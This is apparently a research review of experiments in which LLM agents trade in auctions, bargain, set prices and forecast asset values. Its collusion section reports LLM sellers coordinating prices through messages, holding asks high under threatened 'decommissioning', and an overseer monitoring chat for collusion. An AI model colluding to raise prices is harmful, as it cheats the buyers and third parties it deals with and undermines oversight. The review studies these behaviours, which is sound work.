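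The limit can't be the whole explanation either, because GPT-5.4 mini made nearly twice as many trades as GPT-5.4 under the same limit. A looser limit would help GPT-5.4 finish its trades, but it might not stop Gemini from trading at scattered prices, since Gemini accepts offers while the spread is still wide. A simple experiment would require every improvement to be at least ten cents. If GPT-5.4's efficiency then rose to around 90 per cent, the cause would be the combination of small steps and a short round, which a market designer can easily fix.

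Jia and Yuan's older result supports the same conclusion. Their ChatGPT-4 agents made five or six trades in every round, more than GPT-5.4 did. Their market closed only after three final calls produced no new prices. These looser rules probably helped, since the 2023 model is unlikely to be the better trader.

The experiment also can't show that larger models make worse markets, because it tested only three models from two companies, and only two of them were a larger and a smaller model from the same family. Struski and colleagues say they did not design the experiment to test size, though they mention that Wang, Xu and Zhang (2025) also found larger models trading less like people.

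### Worse than random?

Gode and Sunder (1993) got efficiency close to 100 per cent from programs that quoted at random but never at a loss. GPT-5.4's agents fell far short of that, possibly because of the order-book rules. Suppose a buyer with a value of $3.25 faces an ask of $2.25. A random program picks any bid from zero to $3.25, so it bids at least $2.25, and thereby accepts the ask, on about 31 per cent of its turns. An agent that adds a cent to the standing bid almost never accepts while the spread is wide, so the random program, which doesn't hold out for more profit, reaches a deal sooner.

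Gode and Sunder used different values and costs and did not stop at 300 turns, so the figures are not directly comparable. Low efficiency alone also does not prove that GPT-5.4 is irrational. But the comparison shows that agents who follow an instruction to maximise profit can earn less in total when the rules let everyone wait.

### The same kind of agent with sealed orders

*Who Should Know What?* reports much higher efficiency in a market where agents cannot wait. Three buyers and three sellers each submit one sealed price. The program matches the highest bids with the lowest asks, and each pair trades at the midpoint of its two prices if the bid is at least as high as the ask. The 30 markets have values and costs between 0 and 100. In a third of them the last profitable trade is worth only 2 to 8, and in another third it is worth 35 to 50.

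The experiment varies what the agents know. In the "coarse" condition they see how the buyers rank by value and how the sellers rank by cost, but not the numbers. In the "full" condition they see every value and cost.

| Surplus realised, per cent | Rankings only | All values and costs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9 | 91.0 |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4 | 62.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97 | 78 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6 | 64.1 |
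| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6 | 92.0 |

Full information reduced the surplus for nine of the ten models, all except Gemini 3.7 Flash. The submitted prices still paired buyers and sellers well enough to produce over 99 per cent of the maximum surplus if every pair had traded. But many pairs did not trade, because sellers asked for more and most models' buyers bid less once they knew how much the other side could afford.

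Suppose the buyer's value is 90 and the seller's cost is 30. If neither knows the other's number, a bid of 35 is very risky for the buyer, since the cost might be 60. Once she knows the cost is 30, a bid of 45 looks safe, and the seller may think the same about an ask of 75. The two prices don't meet, and they lose a surplus of 60. Full information did the most harm where the last profitable trade was worth the most. Where that trade was worth little, there was less surplus to bargain over, and several models made more trades with full information than without it.

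Neither trader has clearly made a mistake in this example. For this pair alone, it is an equilibrium for both to name 60, or both 40, or both 80, because neither could then do better by changing only their own price. A bid of 30 and an ask of 90 is also an equilibrium, although it produces no trade. The traders have to settle on the same price without talking, and theory doesn't determine which one. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem doesn't show that the lost surplus was unavoidable, since it applies only when the values are private.

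Full information also reduced the surplus when the buyers were one model and the sellers another. Four of the models were tested this way, and the surplus fell in all six pairings, by 4.9 to 14.6 percentage points. In a smaller test with four models, telling only the buyers the exact numbers reduced the sellers' share, and telling only the sellers raised it. So the agents could use the information to their own advantage, and the surplus fell because both sides did so at once.

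### Why the two studies differ

Gemini 3.1 Pro took part in both experiments, realising 58 to 83 per cent of the surplus in Smith's market and 97 per cent in the market with sealed orders and rankings. Because the model was the same, the gap must come from the markets or the instructions.

The most likely cause is that a sealed order gives the agent only one chance, so it can't start with an extreme price and improve it by a cent. The program also matches buyers with sellers, which Smith's traders had to do themselves, so a strong buyer can't take a seller who would have suited another buyer better. Other differences contribute to the same result. The prompt tells agents to consider the *expected* payoff, the rankings give them a rough idea of how they compare with their rivals, and the rules reject any order that could lose money.

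*Who Should Know What?* gives more weight to markets with more surplus at stake, so missing a trade worth 3 hardly affects the total. It also runs each market for only one round and does not measure how far prices are from the competitive level. Its figure of about 95 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 is therefore evidence that the surplus was realised, but not that prices converged to that level.

The rules also mattered in Chupilkin's experiment, where the sealed call market was 17 percentage points more efficient than the double auction. Agents outbidding each other by a cent at a time can't explain that gap, because each agent acted only once per period. The average number of trades can't explain it either, because the first two trades are worth 115 of the 120 available in gains from trade, and the double auction averaged 2.42 trades. Its efficiency of 71.5 per cent means that the wrong agents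 often traded, or that some periods had very few trades.

His other markets show that trades can happen near the competitive price while much of the surplus is lost. When he paired buyers and sellers at random and each side named one price, completed trades were closer to the competitive price than in any other market, but only 56.4 per cent of the surplus was realised, the lowest share of the five. Random pairing explains part of the loss, since even perfectly honest agents would realise only about 84 per cent on average with these values.

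When only the sellers could post prices, prices were low, as in Smith's test 8, and buyers got 83.7 per cent of the realised surplus. When only the buyers could post prices, they got 14.3 per cent, so the side that set the prices did badly in both cases.

### When agents can answer back

In the sealed auction, two agents who ask for too much have no chance to correct it. *Who Should Know What?* also lets pairs of agents bargain over one item in two, four or six messages, and here full information often helped them agree. The price only divides a fixed surplus, so the study scores how evenly a pair shares it:

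W = 4(v − p)(p − c) / (v − c)²

An even split scores 1, a 75-to-25 split scores 0.75, a 95-to-5 split scores 0.19, and failure to agree scores 0.

With six messages, exact values raised Grok 4.7's agreement rate from 80 to 100 per cent but lowered the score of its completed deals from 0.89 to 0.17. GPT-5.1 showed the same pattern with four messages, as its agreement rate rose from 70 to 93.3 per cent and the score of its deals fell from 0.84 to 0.24. In the auction, the same information had cut Grok 4.7's surplus by more than a third.

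A lopsided split can be rational. When only two messages are allowed, the second can only accept or reject, so the first is a take-it-or-leave-it offer. A responder that cares only about money should accept any gain, so the first agent should demand nearly everything. GPT-5.1 did almost exactly that. With full information, sellers got 97.3 per cent of the surplus when they made the offer and 0.4 per cent when they received it.

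The same theory predicts equally lopsided deals with six messages, because the agent that starts also makes the last offer, on message five, and loses nothing by waiting for it. Grok 4.7's sellers still got 98.7 per cent when they started. Most other models moved towards an even split as conversations got longer. Claude Opus 5.5's score rose from 0.24 with two messages to 0.92 with six, and GPT-6 Sol's rose from 0.06 to 0.83. They shared more equally than the instruction to maximise their own payoff would suggest, even though the prompt stated that fairness earned nothing. GPT-5.1 was in between. Under full information, it often held out until message five, and in 13 of the 17 cases where it did, it then demanded more than it had before.

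Other results were mistakes. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept a losing price in 13 of the 180 negotiations in which it did not know the other side's value or cost. In one case, a buyer with a value of 41.4 accepted a price of 55, then calculated a loss of 13.6 in its private explanation and concluded that it should reject the offer. The explanation contradicted the decision in 11 of the 13 cases. The reply format put the decision before the reasoning, so the model may have decided before it did the calculation. In another negotiation, a Sonnet seller with a cost of 22.4 rejected an offer of 26 on the final message, claiming that it was below cost. Such a bluff can make sense earlier in a negotiation, but at that point it could only lose the seller a gain of 3.6.

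More detail can lower or raise the agents' joint gains. When agents swapped two kinds of resource, exact values reduced GPT-6 Sol's joint gains from 97.7 to 90.8 per cent of the maximum but raised Claude Sonnet 5's from 72.1 to 85.6 per cent. With ten kinds, where good swaps are harder to find, nine of the ten models did better with exact values than with rankings alone.

### What older trading software could do

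Trading software reached competitive prices long before there were LLM agents. ZIP, a program by Cliff and Bruten, adjusts its target profit to recent quotes and trades. GD, by Gjerstad and Dickhaut, uses recent quotes to estimate the chance that someone will accept each possible price, then picks the price with the highest expected profit. GD thus explicitly weighs a better price against the risk of not trading, something GPT-5.4's agents seemed not to do.

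Das, Hanson and colleagues (2001), in *Agent-Human Interactions in the Continuous Double Auction*, ran six experiments at IBM in which such programs traded in the same market as an equal number of people. According to *Studies of interactions between human traders and Algorithmic Trading Systems*, a 2011 Foresight review for the British government co-written by Cliff, people earned 87.6 per cent of what they would have made at the equilibrium price, and the programs earned 102.6 per cent. A group can exceed 100 per cent by getting better prices than the equilibrium price at the other group's expense.

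Das and colleagues had not expected such a gap, because earlier all-human and all-software markets had both been close to perfectly efficient. Prices in the mixed markets also stayed consistently away from equilibrium, even though each group could find the competitive price on its own. All-LLM markets may therefore be a poor guide to what will happen when LLM agents trade with people. An agent that wastes surplus when trading with copies of itself might do well against an impatient human, or much worse against a program like GD.

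In IBM's experiments, unlike the LLM ones, traders acted in real time and could see a list of the best quotes instead of just one on each side. In five of the six experiments, the programs became active about once a second and whenever someone made a quote or a trade, so speed may explain part of their advantage. Foresight describes later experiments in which new orders reached the traders gradually instead of all at once, and the programs no longer had a clear lead. Slowing the programs to human speed also seemed to change how the market behaved, but there were too few experiments to be sure. LLM agents that take turns get no advantage from speed, but in a real-time market a model that reasons for a minute before each bid might be slower than the people it trades with.

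## Are prices away from the competitive level a sign of collusion?

Sellers collude when they keep prices above the competitive level by not competing with one another. They may agree to do this openly, or each may keep its price high because it expects the others to do the same, which is called tacit collusion. Buyers lose out either way, but every seller may be pursuing profit well. A high price could therefore be a sign of skill rather than a failure to find the equilibrium.

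*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) studies a market in which four sellers post prices for similar products that cost 1.00 a unit to make. If they all charge the competitive price of 1.33, each earns about 0.08 per period. If they all charge 2.05, as a monopolist would, each earns 0.20. A seller who cuts to 1.50 while the others stay at 2.05 earns 0.34, a gain of 0.14. But if its rivals then drop to 1.33 permanently and it has to follow, it earns 0.12 less in every later period than if all four had stayed at 2.05, so after two such periods it has lost more than it gained.

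Whether it is rational to keep a price high depends on how rivals would respond to a price cut. A patient seller who expects them to punish a cut should keep the price high, but one who expects no response would earn more by cutting it.

### Two sellers who never talk

Concern about collusion by LLM agents began with posted-price markets like the one in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), where two GPT-4 agents set prices against each other for 300 periods. The agents could not communicate, and their prompts did not mention collusion, but prices still settled above the competitive level and sometimes above the monopoly level. Prices were higher when the prompt repeated that long-run profit was the goal than when it pointed out that a lower price usually increases sales. Fish and colleagues later got similar results with GPT-5.2.

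Fish and colleagues use "collusion" broadly, for any outcome above the competitive level that learning algorithms reach without anyone designing it. By that definition, the high prices are collusion. A stricter definition also requires sellers to deter one another from undercutting, and Fish and colleagues found some evidence of this. When they replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, its next price rose by about 5 per cent of the monopoly markup. So fear of retaliation does raise the agents' prices, but only slightly.

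### Five sellers with a message channel

*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) uses LLM agents as buyers as well as sellers. Five sellers, who each have a cost of $80 per unit, trade with five buyers, who each value a unit at $100, over 30 rounds. Each agent can quote a price for one unit per round. The program then matches bids with asks as in *Who Should Know What?*, and each matched pair trades at the midpoint of its two prices.

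In the basic version, all the agents were GPT-4.1, and each seller could send the other sellers one message per round. Agrawal and colleagues then removed the messages, changed the sellers' model or put the sellers under pressure. In some sessions, an overseer monitored the messages for collusion. In others, a note from the chief executive warned sellers that management was tracking the average price of their trades and would "decommission" them if their margins were too low.

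Agrawal and colleagues measured collusion using prices and the sellers' private plans, which GPT-4.1-mini rated for coordination from 1 (very low) to 4 (very high). When sellers could message each other, their plans scored significantly higher. Their asks also moved closer together and stayed above $90, which Agrawal and colleagues treat as the competitive price. One seller wrote to the others, "Let's hold firm on higher asks for now". Without messages, sellers stopped asking for more than $90 after the first ten rounds.

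The table shows the sellers' profits. Dividing their total profit by the average margin over the $80 cost gives a rough estimate of how many of the 150 possible trades took place.

| Condition | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit | Trades, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| With messages | $90.52 | $451 | 43 |
| Without messages | $87.71 | $613 | 79 |
| Overseer | $86.24 | $365 | 58 |
| Pressure from the chief executive | $96.26 | $378 | 23 |
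| Overseer and pressure | $96.16 | $450 | 28 |
| GPT-4.1 sellers, mixed buyers | $91.44 | $603 | 53 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet sellers, mixed buyers | $88.63 | $536 | 62 |
| Both kinds of seller, mixed buyers | $89.37 | $638 | 68 |

If the sellers with messages formed a cartel, it was unsuccessful, because they earned less than sellers without messages. The profit figures are uncertain, however, since the 95 per cent interval without messages runs from $385 to $919. Messages also cut allocative efficiency from about 53 to 29 per cent, which means fewer trades took place, since every trade creates the same $20 surplus. GPT-4.1 sellers with messages earned about $150 more when some of the buyers were Claude, so changing the buyers affected profits almost as much as removing the messages.

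The chief executive's note probably raised prices without collusion. If managers track a seller's average trade price, the seller does better to miss a trade than to sell at a low price. Agrawal and colleagues also suggest that sellers under pressure may simply have become more reluctant to lower their prices.

The coordination scores should also be read with caution. GPT-4.1-mini gave very similar scores when it rated the same 500 rounds ten times, but it could still be consistently wrong, and no human raters checked its scores. It was also told to count strategies that a seller had only considered. A seller who has read four messages about holding firm will probably mention them in its plan, whether or not it intends to hold firm.

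### What would honest sellers charge?

Struski and colleagues raise the more basic objection that we can call prices above the competitive level collusive only if we assume that LLM agents would reach that level without colluding. In the markets they ran, GPT-5.4 mini's prices stayed above it even though the traders could not exchange messages.

Agrawal and colleagues suggest that a seller who lowers its ask by a cent in a stalled market may be signalling a wish to cooperate. But agents also changed their prices by a cent at a time without any chat, and Struski and colleagues think the agents may simply have been anchoring on the quotes they could see.

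Their eleven sellers are unlikely to have colluded silently in five rounds, because other experiments suggest that large groups find it hard to collude. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), two sellers running a small DeepSeek model needed 195 rounds on average to reach sustained collusion, and four needed 542. Five never reached it within 1,000 rounds. That experiment did, however, use a different market and model.

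The objection is strong against a high price on its own, but weaker against a comparison between sessions with and without messages, because any tendency of GPT-4.1 to ask too much would affect both. Agrawal and colleagues' sellers asked for more when they could send messages, and that difference doesn't depend on the price honest sellers would have reached. The evidence is stronger for asks than for trade prices, because the 95 per cent interval for the average trade price with messages, $88.06 to $92.87, includes $90.

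But a control without messages can't fix the $90 benchmark in Agrawal and colleagues' market, which is only the midpoint of the competitive range. At any price between $80 and $100, five buyers want a unit and five sellers offer one, so every price in that range is a competitive equilibrium. Since there is a buyer for every seller, no seller needs to undercut another, and even the $96 trades were within the competitive range.

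Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, had this kind of problem when piloting a similar double auction and a two-seller pricing game with GPT-6 Luna. Neither gave a usable test of whether collusion persists, because new agents did not behave competitively by default. Adding two sellers to the double auction would help. With seven sellers and five buyers, the competitive price would be exactly $80, and the two sellers left without a buyer would have a reason to undercut the rest.

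### Agreements in writing

Explicit agreements are better evidence of collusion than prices because they don't depend on a benchmark. The forum post *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* collects many. Three buyers and three sellers traded through sealed bids for eight rounds and could message one another. Their prompt told them to maximise profit and stated that another system handled risk checks, but did not suggest coordinating. Sellers proposed minimum prices and took turns winning the best trades. One o4-mini agent wrote, "Plan: each of us asks $102 this round to lift clearing price."

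OpenAI's o3 then read the game logs and gave each agent's conduct an "illegality score" out of 10. The table shows the percentage of games in which each model scored 7 or more.

| Model | Per cent | Model | Per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 75 | Claude Opus 4 | 36 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 32 |
| o4-mini | 62 | Grok 3 Mini Beta | 30 |
| Qwen-3 235B | 57 | DeepSeek V3 | 26 |
| o3 | 51 | GPT-4o | 23 |
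| Mistral Medium 3 | 47 | Grok 3 Beta | 19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39 | | |

The messages are strong evidence of collusion, but the percentages are much less reliable. The only judge was an LLM that was also one of the models under test, and it seems to have counted some ordinary bargaining as collusion. In games where sellers could not message each other, it gave a score of 9 to a Claude Opus 4 seller that repeatedly agreed with a buyer to ask 40 while the buyer bid 64, so that they traded at 52. It gave a 10 to a DeepSeek R1 seller that arranged a trade with a buyer and added "Undercut others." Exchanges may have good reasons to forbid prearranged trades, but a cartel requires sellers not to undercut each other.

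An agreement also doesn't show that the sellers kept to it or that it raised prices. The obvious next step would be to compare prices with and without the chat, which the post doesn't do.

### Undercutting on purpose

When sellers can't talk to each other, an experimenter can make one of them undercut the others and see how they respond. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) does this by copying a running market. Suppose two sellers each charge 1.81. In the copy, the program forces one seller to charge 1.63 for one period and keeps everything else the same, including the random seeds behind the models' replies. If the rival then charges 1.63 in the copy and 1.81 in the original, it has matched the whole cut.

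Cutting a price in response to a rival's cut does not prove punishment, because a seller who only wants the most profit this period would also lower its price somewhat. In Tran and Yu's market, such a seller would lower its price by 29 to 44 per cent of the rival's cut. Fish and colleagues found that their agents' prices tended to follow the rival's earlier price, which is consistent with both punishment and this simpler behaviour.

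Tran and Yu tested nine prompted pricing agents, and only GPT-5.2 punished undercutting. It matched the cut in full, though only two of its eight sessions had reached a cartel-like outcome. Some other agents charged high prices for reasons unrelated to their rivals. For example, Qwen3-8B charged well above the monopoly price, but when Tran and Yu multiplied all the money amounts by ten, it charged slightly less than the monopoly price. A change of currency unit should make no difference to a cartel, so the high prices probably came from a bias toward certain numbers.

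Tran and Yu also trained copies of a very small model against different rivals. Copies trained against a rival that imitated their last price learned to keep prices high, and so did some of those trained against a rival that cheated. When each kind played against itself, both made about 96 per cent of the extra profit available to a monopolist. Their prices and profits would not have distinguished them, but the copies trained against the imitator ignored a price cut entirely, while those trained against the cheat matched it in full.

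A rival's clear response to undercutting may not be enough to deter it. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) repeated the test on 1,024 pairs of Q-learning agents, simple programs that learn by trial and error which prices are profitable. In 1,013 pairs, the rival cut its price after a forced undercut. But in 1,023 pairs, at least one agent could still have earned more by departing from its usual pricing. A proper test therefore has to check both that the rival responds and that undercutting is unprofitable.

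Lee's experiment shows that a high price can mean different things. Four sellers, all copies of the same cheap model with little or no reasoning, set prices for 200 periods without communicating. On a scale where 0 is the competitive profit and 100 the monopoly profit, Claude Haiku 4.5 sellers averaged 79, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite sellers 72, and sellers using a DeepSeek model 24. GPT-5 nano sellers had the highest average price, 2.62, but scored −15 because their prices drove away too many buyers. In four of the 20 Gemini runs, the sellers stayed at their opening price of 3.00 and earned less than half the competitive profit, yet described this in their notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

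The Claude and Gemini sellers also rarely responded to undercutting by lowering their own prices. Across all of Lee's markets, excluding the first 30 periods, Gemini did so after 22 per cent of new undercuts and Claude after 18 per cent, although some of the undercuts were probably only a cent or two. When different models shared a market, DeepSeek profited most by pricing slightly below the others, while Gemini kept its prices up and earned less than DeepSeek or Claude. Lee compares this to price leadership, in which one firm holds the price up and the others sell more by staying just below it. The leader can still earn more than it would under full competition, so Gemini's high price was not necessarily a mistake.

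## Do LLM traders create price bubbles?

In the goods markets described so far, it was often hard to say whether a price was too high. In Agrawal and colleagues' market, for example, every price between $80 and $100 was competitive. Experiments with a financial asset avoid this problem. Every owner of a share receives the same dividends, and every trader knows the average dividend, so anyone can calculate what the share is worth, which is called its fundamental value. A bubble is a rise in price far above that value, often followed by a crash.

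A share is worth the same to everyone, so trading it creates no surplus and only moves money between traders. Researchers therefore look at how far prices stray from the fundamental value instead of measuring efficiency.

### Working out what a share is worth

In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) gave each trader four shares and 100 units of cash. In each of 30 rounds, a share paid a dividend of either 0.4 or 1.0 with equal probability, and cash earned 5 per cent interest. After the last round, they bought back every share for 14.

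To find the value, start at the end. A share held through round 30 pays 0.70 on average and then brings in 14, for a total of 14.70. Putting 14 in cash also yields 14.70, so in round 30 a share is worth 14. In round 29 a share pays 0.70 and is then worth 14, which is the same calculation, and so on back to the first round. The value is always

0.70 / 0.05 = 14

It can still make sense to pay more than the 14 a share is worth. At a price of 28, a share pays 0.70 a round while the same amount of cash earns 1.40, so buying is worthwhile only if someone will pay at least 28.70 in the next round. A trader who expects that price can buy at 28 despite knowing the share is worth less, but whoever holds it at the end gets only 14.

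People do create bubbles in such markets. Vernon Smith, Gerry Suchanek and Arlington Williams showed in 1988 that prices could rise far above the fundamental value and then crash, even when traders had full information about that value. *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (Lopez-Lira, 2025) cites later experiments in which finance professionals also produced bubbles and trading experience alone did not prevent them. It also cites a study that attributes bubbles to confusion about the fundamental value. An LLM agent that can calculate this value by dividing 0.70 by 0.05 should not have that confusion, but it might still speculate on what others will pay.

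### Six models compared with 342 people

Henning and colleagues ran three markets for each of six models, with 20 copies of the same model trading in each market. They instructed the agents to maximise their earnings, told them about the final payment of 14, and warned them about paying more than that near the end. They also ran 19 markets with 342 people in total under nearly the same rules.

The table gives the average price and the typical distance from 14. The typical distance is the square root of the average squared distance that Henning and colleagues report.

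| Traders | Average price | Typical distance from 14 | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.65 | 0.7 | close to 14 throughout |
| GPT-4o | 14.94 | 0.9 | close to 14 throughout |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 13.43 | 1.8 | fell well below 14, then recovered |
| Mistral Large | 15.17 | 2.4 | small bubble, then a fall below 14 |
| Grok-2 | 18.17 | 4.2 | bubble and crash |
| GPT-3.5 | 16.48 | 5.1 | steady rise without a crash |
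| People | 31.31 | 20.7 | large bubbles, with prices up to 102 |

The two figures for GPT-3.5 are inconsistent, because an average of 16.48 with as little variation as Henning and colleagues report would imply a typical distance of about 2.6. Whichever is correct, no model came close to the human figure, and Grok-2's highest price was 22. The human figure is also an understatement, because it comes from the average of the 19 markets, and individual markets strayed further.

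Henning and colleagues conclude that LLM agents price assets much more rationally than people and should not replace them in market experiments. They are right about the size of the bubbles, but they classified three of the six models as closest to the human pattern, so it would be too strong to say that LLMs don't form bubbles.

Even GPT-4o's agents, whose prices stayed near 14, expected prices to rise. When the price averaged 14.94, they forecast an average of 17.06 for ten rounds later. If they believed this, they should have wanted more shares. Over ten rounds, 14.94 in cash would grow to 24.34, while a share would bring in 25.86 (8.80 in dividends and interest plus 17.06 from the sale). These are averages over many agents and rounds, but they suggest that the agents' orders did not follow from their forecasts.

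In three further markets, four copies of each model traded together. Prices stayed near 14 in two of them, and the third had a clear bubble, though it was smaller than the bubbles in human markets. The models' average final wealth ranged from 668.51 for Grok-2 to 689.56 for Mistral Large. An agent that never traded would have ended with about 674, so the best model finished only about 2 per cent ahead of that. The ranking may be mostly luck because it is based on only three markets.

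### When forecasts set the price

In another type of experiment, participants only forecast the price, and a formula turns their forecasts into the actual price. They earn up to 1,300 points a period for accuracy and nothing if they miss by 7 or more. Del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025), in *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, ran two such markets with six copies of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 over 50 periods. If f is the average forecast, the price, apart from a small random term, is

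positive feedback: p = 20/21 · (f + 3)

negative feedback: p = 20/21 · (123 − f)

The first market resembles a stock market, where people who expect a high price buy more and push the price up. The second resembles farming, where producers who expect a high price grow more and push the price down. In both, if everyone forecasts 60, the price will be 60.

If all six participants forecast 70, the price under negative feedback is about 50.5, and they earn nothing. Under positive feedback the price is about 69.5, and each earns about 1,294 points, so they have little reason to change their forecasts. If five forecast 70 under positive feedback and the sixth forecasts the fundamental value of 60, the price is about 67.9 and the sixth earns nothing.

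People played both games in a 2009 experiment. With negative feedback, their prices reached 60 within about ten periods, but with positive feedback, prices swung around 60, sometimes until the end. GPT-4 took 10 to 15 periods to reach 60 with negative feedback, and with positive feedback it settled quickly at a price slightly above 60. GPT-3.5 took about 25 periods with negative feedback, and with positive feedback its prices made large, slow swings and did not settle.

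Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues also estimated how much of the latest price change each forecaster expected to continue. People's average was 0.67 with positive feedback, so after a rise of 3 they added about 2 to their forecasts. Their average with negative feedback was zero. GPT-4 came close to both figures, while GPT-3.5 followed trends more strongly than people did. The LLM agents' strategies varied less than people's. GPT-4's prices converged only when its prompt included at least its last three replies, even though it always had the full price history.

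One of GPT-3.5's bubbles ended because an agent gave a price forecast 2.5 lower than its previous one, even though it had predicted in words that the price would continue to rise. The price stopped rising, and the other agents gradually lowered their forecasts too. The first agent's lower forecast probably came from the high temperature setting, since the agent had not noticed that the asset was overpriced.

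### Bubbles that hit the ceiling

*Machine Spirits* (Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models in a harder version of the stock-like market. In a 2008 experiment, people produced very large bubbles in this version. The dividend averages 3 and the interest rate is 5 per cent, so the fundamental value is again 60. The agents don't know the price formula, and they learn that forecasts are capped at 1,000 only if they try to exceed the cap.

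Saxena and colleagues count it as a bubble when the price stays above 300 for at least three periods. The table covers people and nine of the models. Its prices are averages over all runs and were converted from the paper's measures of overpricing.

| Forecasters | Runs with a bubble, per cent | Average price | Average peak | Periods to reach the peak | Periods to fall by half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
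| People | 83 | 204 | 790 | 15.6 | 3.2 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 430 | 913 | 7.5 | 13.7 |
| OLMO-Think | 100 | 425 | 954 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 100 | 255 | 919 | 6.6 | 8.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 40 | 187 | 428 | 12.7 | 12.3 |
| o3 | 100 | 145 | 810 | 8.2 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 0 | 76 | 95 | – | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 60 | 66 | – | – |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0 | 61 | 61 | – | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0 | 60 | 60 | – | – |

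The highest possible price is 955, which occurs if everyone forecasts 1,000. OLMO-Think, a small open model from the research institute Ai2, had an average peak of 954, so its bubbles probably stopped growing only because of this limit. People's bubbles grew more slowly than those of any of these models, and only o3's bubbles burst faster than people's.

GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed at or very near 60. The seven other models without bubbles had small but persistent errors. Saxena and colleagues suggest that bubbles need a model that can project a curve and readily does so, but is not capable enough to settle on the fundamental value. With 15 models this is only a rough pattern, but they tested part of it directly. Qwen3-14B formed a bubble in all 20 runs with reasoning mode on and in none of 40 with it off.

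They then put six different models in one market and repeated the experiment 50 times. Only two of the six models formed bubbles when trading with copies of themselves, but about half of the mixed runs had a bubble. In 12 per cent of runs, the turbulence came only in the second half, after a fairly calm start. Testing a model only with copies of itself may therefore not show how it will affect a market that includes other models.

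### Why the results differ

The forecasting markets of del Rio-Chanona and Saxena use almost the same formula, but in one the agents forecast the next price and in the other the price two periods after the latest one known. As a result, the same trend-following can slow a price rise in the first market and speed it up in the second. Suppose the price has just risen by 10 per cent to 200, and everyone expects 10 per cent growth to continue. In the first market they forecast 220, and the new price is 212, a rise of only 6 per cent. In the second they forecast 242, and the new price is 233, a rise of nearly 17 per cent.

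Henning and colleagues' design discourages bubbles in other ways. Buyers need cash, and the experimenters promise to redeem every share for 14 on a known date. In Saxena and colleagues' market, nobody redeems the shares, and forecasters can predict a higher price without spending any money. They also earn points for accuracy rather than for buying at low prices.

But people also produced large bubbles under Henning and colleagues' rules, so the design can't fully explain why the LLM agents in that study did not. The choice of models probably matters too. All five models that formed bubbles in the 2026 experiment can reason at length before answering, and Henning and colleagues tested no such models. The two studies therefore don't contradict each other, but the newer one shows that LLM markets don't always avoid bubbles.

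The results do agree that the model matters. GPT-3.5 was the least stable model in both studies that tested it, and in each study prices stayed close to the fundamental value when copies of at least one stronger model traded with each other.

### Strategies written into the prompt

The agents in these experiments were told, or had an incentive, to earn as much as possible. Lopez-Lira instead gave agents different trading strategies in a simulated stock market with a standing order book. Each share pays an average dividend of 1.40 and the interest rate is 5 per cent, so a share is worth 28. The prompts described one agent as a value investor, another as a momentum trader who follows price trends, and another as a contrarian who trades against market sentiment.

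The agents acted in line with these roles. One agent, whose prompt read, "You are a speculator who tries to profit from market inefficiencies," divided 1.40 by 0.05 to get 28, noted that the market price of 29 was slightly higher, and offered to sell 1,000 shares at 29.50.

Lopez-Lira found that prices could form a bubble or adjust too little, depending on the mix of strategies. The agents also followed their instructions when this lost them money, and he concluded that they pursue profit only if the prompt tells them to. Bubbles in this market therefore result largely from what the experimenter wrote. A momentum trader that keeps buying an overpriced share may simply be following its prompt, so its losses don't show that it is bad at seeking profit.

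Small changes in wording also affect agents trying to earn as much as possible. When Saxena and colleagues turned off Qwen3-14B's reasoning but added advice to look for curves and accelerating trends in the price, bubbles formed in 52 per cent of runs instead of none.

### Unlike people, or irrational?

Agents that keep the price near 14 behave differently from people, but that doesn't make them worse traders. In a market of Claude copies, there was no bubble to profit from, and no trader paid 60 for a share that would soon bring in 14. Trading only redistributes wealth, so the total would have been the same at any price, but no trader suffered a large loss.

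The best strategy would be different in a human market. A trader who sold all four shares in round 15 at 31.31, the average human price, would end with about 150 more than the 674 earned by not trading. One who bought before the rise and sold near the top would earn even more. An agent that sold as soon as the price passed 14 would miss most of this profit. Henning and colleagues did not put people and LLM agents in the same market, so their results don't show whether the calmest models would have taken the opportunity.

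A bubble does not prove that traders are irrational, either. In Saxena and colleagues' market, everyone's forecasts can be exactly right while the price follows

p = 60 + c · 1.05ᵗ

where t is the period and c is any positive number. The part of the price above 60 grows by 5 per cent a period, which makes up for the low dividend. Most of the human and Qwen3-14B bubbles grew significantly faster than this, but only 17 per cent of o3's did. That does not make o3's bubbles rational. If its price opened below 100, as the instructions suggested, growth at 5 per cent would take more than 35 periods to reach 300, and o3 peaked after about eight. The rises were probably too short for the statistical test to detect the difference.

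Systematic forecast errors are better evidence of individual mistakes. Saxena and colleagues found them in 75 per cent of Qwen3-14B agents and 69 per cent of people. But such errors also appeared in 81 per cent of GPT-4.1 agents, whose prices stayed near 60, so the test can detect errors that have very little effect.

The most informative experiment put one copy of Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5 Mini in a market with five copies of Qwen3-14B. Both models at first forecast the fundamental value of 60, as they had in markets with only their own copies. That forecast earns nothing during a bubble, and both switched to following the trend. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out that always predicting the fundamental value is not necessarily rational, because a rational forecaster takes the others' behaviour into account.

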